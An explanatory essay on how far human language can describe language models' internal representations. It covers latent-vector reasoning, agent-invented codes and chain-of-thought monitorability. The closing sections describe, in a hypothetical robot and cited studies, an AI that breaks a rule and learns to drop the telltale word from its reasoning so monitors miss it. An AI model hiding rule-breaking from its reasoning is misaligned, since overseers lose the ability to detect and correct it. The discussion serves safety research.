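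The lens often finds words that appear in neither the input nor the output. When Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers contain "spider". Replacing the "spider" direction with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

Gurnee and colleagues then split the vectors for various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside accounted for only 6 to 7% of a typical vector's variance. Yet when the model had to name something it was thinking of, swapping this part for another item's put that item among the five most probable answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped.

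To block the J-space, they removed the ten strongest word directions at every token across a range of layers, sparing words the model was about to write. The effects varied greatly by task:

- Reasoning that needs an unstated intermediate step, as in the spider example, fell to nearly zero under the strongest blocking. Translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and recall of trivia fell well below the level of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.
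- Multiple-choice questions, judgments of sentiment and grammar, and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected.
- Arithmetic problems suffered much less when the model could write out its steps.

A single piece of information can serve both kinds of task. After reading a Spanish passage, the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model answered "French" and "Victor Hugo", but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was also present in the J-space during the continuation, so an observer would have read a correct label that didn't control the behaviour.

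Gurnee and colleagues describe the surviving abilities as automatic and the impaired ones as flexible. They say they can't reliably predict which kind a new task will be, and they suggest that independence from the J-space could define "automatic". Automatic tasks would then bypass the J-space by definition. They also warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass it.

### How much words could cover

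At every layer, the J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. The figure doesn't show that human words can cover only a tenth of what a language model does.

Variance measures the size of a signal, not its importance, and the 6 to 7% inside the J-space had most of the influence on what the model reported. The lens is also limited to single tokens, so "prompt injection" can appear only as two separate words. Most importantly, the J-space contains only what the model is ready to output, and people could describe more of the model than that. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters. People have words for numbers,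 but none appeared in the J-space until someone asked for the count, and the model then answered "46". Many of the features outside the J-space likewise concern syntax and bookkeeping, for which linguists and programmers already have terms.

The limit therefore applies most directly to a model's reports about itself. An outside network can label representations that the model isn't ready to express. Natural language autoencoders recover well over half of an activation's variance from a few paragraphs of text, though not all the claims in those paragraphs are true. None of these figures measures how much of the remaining variance has no human word.

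### Whether a longer description is enough

One objection to coining new words is that people can describe an unfamiliar concept by combining words they already have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that this may be possible for any concept but consider it too cumbersome for regular use. Their follow-up experiments support the objection for machines, since long definitions scored 83% on average and the most common synonyms 25%. In the warehouse example, no single word describes the braking pattern, but "loose glassware, or a heavy load on a wet ramp" describes it exactly.

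A complete description can be too long to be useful. Suppose each of the 256 numbers in the robot's hidden vector has eight distinguishable levels, or 3 bits, for a total of 768 bits. A word chosen from a vocabulary of 1,024 carries at most 10 bits, so a full description takes at least 77 words. Real English would take more, because predictable words carry less information. If the vector changes ten times a second, the foreman would have to read over 46,000 words a minute. A useful description therefore has to leave out most of the vector. An invented word can shorten the description of a recurring pattern, but people first have to learn its meaning from a long definition or from examples.

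There is less evidence that people would understand such definitions. Plug-in evaluation tests the definitions on models, and a person who read the definition of the word for wrong answers might think it meant "confused" or "misspelled". The chess study offers a small test with people. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as improving the placement of one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's and exploiting weaknesses. A grandmaster understands every part of that description, but it also fits much ordinary good chess, so it would seldom identify AlphaZero's move.

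Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, one grandmaster summed up the plan well, noting that White was a pawn down but in no hurry because Black had no active moves. In a later puzzle on the same concept, AlphaZero advanced a pawn instead of trying to win back material. The grandmaster considered the move but rejected it because Black could keep the extra material.

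## What is gained and lost by using human language instead of a machine-only one

A system might work better without having to use human words if some of its representations don't match any. Researchers have tested this by building language models that reason in vectors, or pass vectors to each other, and comparing them with models that write text.

### How much a word and a vector can hold

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 15.6 bits (log₂ 50,000). An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, about the maximum that 4,200 tokens can carry. By this count, a model that replaces an activation with one token of text discards more than 99.9% of the bits.

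However, storage size greatly overstates the information a system uses, because the numbers in an activation are partly predictable from one another and small changes to them often have no effect on the output. Claude Shannon's formula for a noisy channel limits a number with signal strength S and noise strength N to ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits. If the noise is as strong as the signal, the limit is half a bit per number, or 2,048 bits for the whole activation. That is still as much as 131 tokens, but only 1/32 of the storage size.

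A code that preserves more detail can also be harder for a model to generate, because the model has to get each detail right. In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) compressed written solutions to arithmetic problems into eight vectors of 512 numbers each. A decoder restored 96.8% of unseen solutions word for word, and a model that had to generate such vectors from the question alone answered 47.1% of problems correctly. With 32 vectors, exact restoration rose to 99.4%, but accuracy fell to 25.4%. With eight vectors, corrupting the solutions and their codes during training lowered exact restoration from 99.8% to 96.8% and raised accuracy from 43.8% to 47.1%.

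Comparing bits also understates how much information a model can carry forward when it reasons in text. Attention lets later tokens draw on the activations for earlier ones, so not everything has to be put into words. But in an ordinary language model, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a written token. Each token records one choice. If the model gives "left" a probability of 55% and "right" 45%, then writes "left", the text doesn't show that "right" was almost as likely.

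### Reasoning in hidden vectors

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method that lets a model reason without putting each step into words. The model feeds its last layer's activation back in as the next input, instead of the embedding of a word it has just written. After a fixed number of these steps, it returns to text and writes its answer.

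Training begins with written solutions. In each later stage, vectors replace one more of the written steps, starting from the first, and the loss counts only the text that remains. The vectors therefore only have to help the model predict that text, and don't have to encode the steps they replaced.

The experiments used GPT-2, which was already an old model in 2024. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. In ProsQA, the model must work out which of two invented categories something belongs to by finding a path through statements such as "every grimpus is a rorpus". The numbers in brackets are the average number of tokens and vectors the model generated.

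| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% (25.0) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| Answer only | 16.5% (2.2) | 76.7% (8.2) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% (8.2) | 76.1% (14.2) |
| Same stages, blank "pause" tokens in place of vectors | 24.1% (2.2) | 96.6% (8.2) |

On the maths problems, Coconut recovered about two thirds of the benefit of written reasoning with a third of the steps. On ProsQA it did much better than written reasoning. Hao and colleagues think this is because the vectors can represent several possible paths at once. In one example, the model first gave the highest probability, 33%, to a category called "lempus", but a step later it gave 87% to a category on a different branch. A written chain would probably have committed to "lempus".

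The last row of the table weakens this explanation. Pause tokens are all identical, so they can't pass a list of open paths back to the first layer, yet they worked almost as well as the vectors on ProsQA. Most of the gain on ProsQA must therefore have come from the staged training. The vectors made a clear difference only on the maths problems, where they scored ten percentage points higher than pause tokens but still lower than text.

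Newer methods have narrowed that gap. Ouali and colleagues' system, FLaRe, generates its eight vectors in parallel, starting from random noise and refining them over several steps, guided by the question. The same model then writes the answer. In a final stage of training, the system generates several sets of vectors for new questions and learns from the sets that decode to the right answer. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for three model sizes, in billions of parameters. KaVa is the best earlier hidden-vector method in the comparison.

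| Method | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 59.7% | 62.5% | 72.4% |
| Answer only | 27.3% | 35.0% | 39.2% |
| Coconut | 28.2% | 36.1% | 45.3% |
| KaVa | 46.9% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| FLaRe | 53.8% | 59.1% | 65.2% |

In a separate speed test with the middle model, FLaRe used only two refinement steps, reached 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning and answered 3.9 times as fast. It had an advantage, since it was trained on extra solutions and questions that most of the other methods did not get. It also transferred less well than written reasoning to a different set of problems, many of which contain irrelevant numbers. On these, the middle model scored 58.8% with FLaRe and 66.5% with written reasoning.

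*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) reports near-equal accuracy for reasoning in vectors and written reasoning with a 3-billion-parameter model. Writing out formulas took 2.5 times as long as reasoning in vectors, and writing out ordinary sentences took 6.9 times as long, not counting the time to write the answer. Much of the 6.9-fold difference therefore comes from leaving out prose, which a model can also do by writing formulas.

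Training a model to reason in vectors instead of words can take a lot of computing time. In Coconut, each vector depends on the one before, so the model can't process a whole solution at once as it can with text. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports that this kind of training takes about ten times as long as its own method when there are ten steps. Its method was also about 8% more accurate than Coconut on maths problems, and 2.66 times as fast as written reasoning.

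Another approach builds the extra computation into the model from the start. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the Ouro models, which run the same layers up to four times before producing each token. The 2.6-billion-parameter version scored 90.9% on a set of harder maths problems, compared with 62.3% for Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It was slightly better on one test of general knowledge and reasoning (55.7% against 53.7%) and worse on a programming test (78.7% against 84.8%).

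These comparisons pair a small model with a larger one, but the two don't use the same amount of computation. Four passes through 2.6 billion weights take about as much computation as one pass through 10.4 billion, which is more than the Qwen3 model needs, so looping mainly saves memory. Ouro was also trained on different text, with a large share of mathematics in the later stages, so the loops may not explain the whole difference. When Zhu and colleagues trained versions that also write out their reasoning, the 2.6-billion-weight model scored 64.7% on a 2024 mathematics competition and the larger Qwen3 model scored 73.0%. Further reinforcement learning brought no significant gain, partly because the usual software is designed for a fixed number of passes.

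### Passing vectors between models

Models that work together can also share their caches instead of text. As a language model reads, each layer caches two vectors per token, a key and a value, so that later tokens can attend to them. In a model with 32 layers and 1,024 16-bit numbers in each vector, the cache takes up 32 × 2 × 1,024 × 16 bits, or just over a million bits, per token. A model that receives another's cache can use the other's computations without reading a summary of them.

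*Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (Ramesh and Li, 2025) combined one model's activation with another's partway through the second model's layers. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) trained a network to convert one model's cache for use by another. Both papers report higher accuracy than exchanging text, with less computation or time.

The savings from exchanging vectors directly apply only to models that use the same numbers for the same meanings or have a converter. Ten different models form 10 × 9 = 90 sender-receiver pairs, and each pair may need its own converter. Translating everything into one common set of vectors would reduce the number of converters, but a new model would still need training before it could take part. Models that share English can communicate immediately, and people can take part too.

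### What readable text is good for

When a model reasons in text, people can edit the reasoning to change its answer. Ouali and colleagues tested how reliably this works for different kinds of reasoning. They changed one number in a maths problem, then replaced the model's reasoning for the original problem with its reasoning for the changed one. If the answer depends on the reasoning, it should then fit the changed problem. With written reasoning, it did so 97% of the time. With reasoning in hidden vectors, the figure was 37% for FLaRe, 32% and 28% for two other methods, and 7% for Coconut.

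Some of FLaRe's failures occurred because its reasoning about the changed problem was already wrong. On pairs of problems that the model could solve, its answers followed the inserted reasoning 76% of the time, down from 91% before the final stage of training. That stage raised accuracy from 55.3% to 59.1%, but afterwards the model's answers depended less on the reasoning that people could inspect.

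Human language also comes with a large supply of training data, and hidden-vector methods still depend on it. When Coconut was trained without the stages that start from written solutions, it did no better than a model trained on answers alone. FLaRe learned its vectors from 385,000 problems with written solutions. So far, these systems have mostly learned to compress human reasoning, so they provide little evidence about what a model would invent without it.

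The most useful text does not have to be ordinary English. Eight vectors were enough to restore 98.5% of solutions written as bare formulas, but only 43.8% of the same solutions written in sentences. Models trained on the formulas were also more accurate. A line such as "5 × 3 = 15" is much shorter than a sentence about five boxes of three eggs, and a person can still read and correct it.

Shared words help agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and the language-grounded agents of Toquebiau and colleagues even outperformed agents that developed their own codes. But someone has to supply the labels, although LICORICE reduced the number needed from millions to a few thousand at most. Making a model base its decisions on named concepts can also lower accuracy, as it did for the bird photographs, and readable labels can make people overconfident.

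FLaRe illustrates the last problem. A decoder can turn its eight vectors back into a written solution. For the middle-sized model, that solution reached the right answer 62.6% of the time, while the model's own answer, based on the same vectors, was right 59.1% of the time. So in at least 3.5% of cases, a person would have read a correct solution while the model gave a wrong answer. The decoder writes one token at a time and can correct for a slightly faulty vector, so its text may be better than the reasoning it is supposed to report.

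Reasoning that the model writes for itself can mislead in a similar way. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that a decisive part of the computation often happens in hidden activations before it appears in the text. It cites work in which a model's activations predicted whether its answer would be correct before it had finished writing the reasoning. The text may therefore report a conclusion the model had already reached. It can still be useful, but someone who stops the model after the third written step may be too late to change the answer.

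### Symbols that agents invent

Some researchers think human language limits machines. Liu (2025), in *AI Mother Tongue*, calls it a "magnificent cage" for AI systems. Human language is ambiguous and developed for social life, and a system that learns from human text takes on these features. Liu would give agents a set of blank symbols and let them work out the meanings, while researchers compile a dictionary from the agents' behaviour. The dictionary would keep a link to human language, but outside the agents.

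In Liu's experiment, an image network supplies two agents with a shared codebook of symbols. The agents play a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The first agent sees a picture of a digit and sends a short string of symbols, and the second replies with another. A fixed rule counts a string as cooperation if its first symbol is in the lower half of the codebook, and as defection otherwise. The agents' joint reward is 8 or 10 points if both cooperate, depending on the round, 3 or 4 if only one does, and 0 if neither does.

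The agents with the codebook settled on cooperation within about 200 rounds. Agents without it needed about 9,000, and agents trained with extra incentives to send and use informative messages had not settled after 10,000. Liu concludes that a built-in symbol system works better than such incentives, and that projecting human language onto agents makes communication less efficient.

The experiment doesn't support the second conclusion, because none of the agents used human language. The incentives in the failed method reward informative signals, whatever symbols carry them. The game also requires little communication. Since cooperation always earns the highest joint reward, both agents can send the same cooperative string every time, and a message that never changes carries no information. The agents more or less did this after round 200. Liu suggests that one string might mean "feigning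 defection to ultimately cooperate" and another a wait-and-see strategy, but tests neither reading. Only the meaning the designer put into the rule affects the moves.

A better test of the idea would need a task in which agents must communicate, and a comparison group that uses human words. Liu plans to apply the method to the strategy game StarCraft II, where messages could matter a great deal.

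### People who learn the machine's tokens

Another proposal is to make the machine's language easier for people to learn. In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) trained agents to communicate with tokens that are vectors, so some tokens are closer together than others. In a game about a parent searching for a lost child on a nine-by-nine grid, the agents used nine tokens. Each referred to a patch of the grid, and tokens with similar vectors tended to refer to neighbouring patches. A choice among nine tokens carries at most 3.2 bits, about half the 6.3 bits needed to identify one of 81 cells, so the parent still had to search.

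Karten and colleagues then had people play with an agent, 20 times as the child and 20 times as the parent. The screen showed the tokens as numbered points on a map of their vectors. For half of the 76 participants whose results counted, the points had the same layout but the tokens were unrelated codes in random order. Nobody told the participants what any token meant.

Teams with the structured tokens needed 12.74 steps on average to find the child, compared with 13.64 for teams with the unrelated codes. The difference is statistically significant but only 7%. It came mostly from games in which the person was the child and sent the token, where the averages were 13.09 and 14.54 steps. When the person was the parent and had to interpret the agent's token, the difference was not significant. People therefore learned to send the code somewhat better than they learned to understand it, but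 a foreman supervising a robot mainly needs to understand it.

Participants also became faster at choosing tokens with practice, especially structured ones, though Karten and colleagues did not directly observe their performance improving over the trials. No group used ordinary words such as "top left", which a child could send without practice. The study therefore shows that structure makes a machine's language easier to learn, but it doesn't show whether learning it is worth the effort.

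A second experiment tested how often agents should send messages. People steered a car through a junction without seeing the other cars, which agents drove. They avoided a collision in 74.6% of trials when the agents sent a message at every step, 80.1% when the agents sent about half as many, and 79.1% with the fewest. People also reacted fastest at the middle rate, in 0.98 seconds, compared with 1.12 with constant messages and 1.16 with the fewest. The program translated the agents' code into warning triangles on the map, so participants didn't have to learn it. The result would therefore apply equally to a robot that prints English, because even correct labels can help less when they come too often.

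### Keeping reasoning readable

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue for protecting the readable reasoning that language models already produce. A person or another model can monitor it for signs of harmful intentions, though they acknowledge that this will miss some misbehaviour. Their argument rests partly on the fact that an ordinary model, unlike one trained with Coconut, has to write down some intermediate results when a task takes more steps than it has layers for, and a monitor can read them. They ask developers to measure how well monitors can use a model's reasoning and to consider this when deciding how to train and release the model.

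This argument weakens as models do more computation between written tokens. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a theoretical construction in which a looped model writes down only one of every L steps, so with L = 4, a 40-step calculation would leave 10 steps in the text. The paper's implications for practical models are conjectures without experimental support. Zhu and colleagues see an advantage in loops because Ouro's successive passes agree better with its final output than written reasoning does. Each pass can also produce a provisional next token that someone could read, but that token doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

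Reasoning can also lose its value while remaining in plain English. Suppose the warehouse robot is forbidden to cross a wet ramp but does so on 10 of every 100 trips because it is quicker. It mentions the ramp in its reasoning on 8 of those 10 trips and on no others. A foreman who reads "ramp" knows the robot is about to cross. When the reasoning doesn't mention the ramp, the chance of a crossing is 2 in 92, or about 2%.

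Now suppose the trainers deduct 2 points whenever the reasoning mentions crossing the ramp. A normal trip earns 10 points, and the ramp saves 1 point's worth of time. The possible totals are

- crossing and writing about it: 10 + 1 − 2 = 9
- not crossing: 10
- crossing without writing about it: 10 + 1 = 11

The trainers want the second outcome, but the third earns the most reward. If training leads there without changing how often the robot crosses, the word "ramp" disappears from its reasoning, and a foreman who judged the robot by that reasoning would think the problem was solved. Anyone reading it could only estimate a 10% chance of a crossing on every trip. The reasoning used to carry about 0.33 bits of information about whether the robot would cross, and now it carries none.

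The penalty has this effect because it depends on the text, not on what the text describes. A label-prediction reward avoids the problem as long as a program can check each label against the correct one, since a pleasant but false label gets no reward. Nobody has a list of correct labels for what a model intends, so a grader can only judge whether the model's reasoning looks right. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cites some evidence of this danger from Skaf and colleagues (2025), in whose work models trained under supervision of their written reasoning kept using a strategy that the text no longer showed.

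Training can put pressure on the reasoning text even without an explicit penalty. A grader that sees the reasoning along with the answer may give a higher score when the reasoning sounds careful, and training then favours careful-sounding text. Developers can prevent this by showing the grader only the answer. Training still has some influence on the reasoning, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, and habits learned in one may spread to the other. Hiding the reasoning from the grader also removes any reward for keeping it readable, so its language can drift, as it does between cooperating agents.

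In documents from September 2026, OpenAI reports reduced monitorability for the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, and describes the practice of hiding that reasoning from automated graders. Reduced monitorability doesn't by itself mean that a model is concealing anything, because a model that can do more of a task before it has to write something down also gives a monitor less to read.
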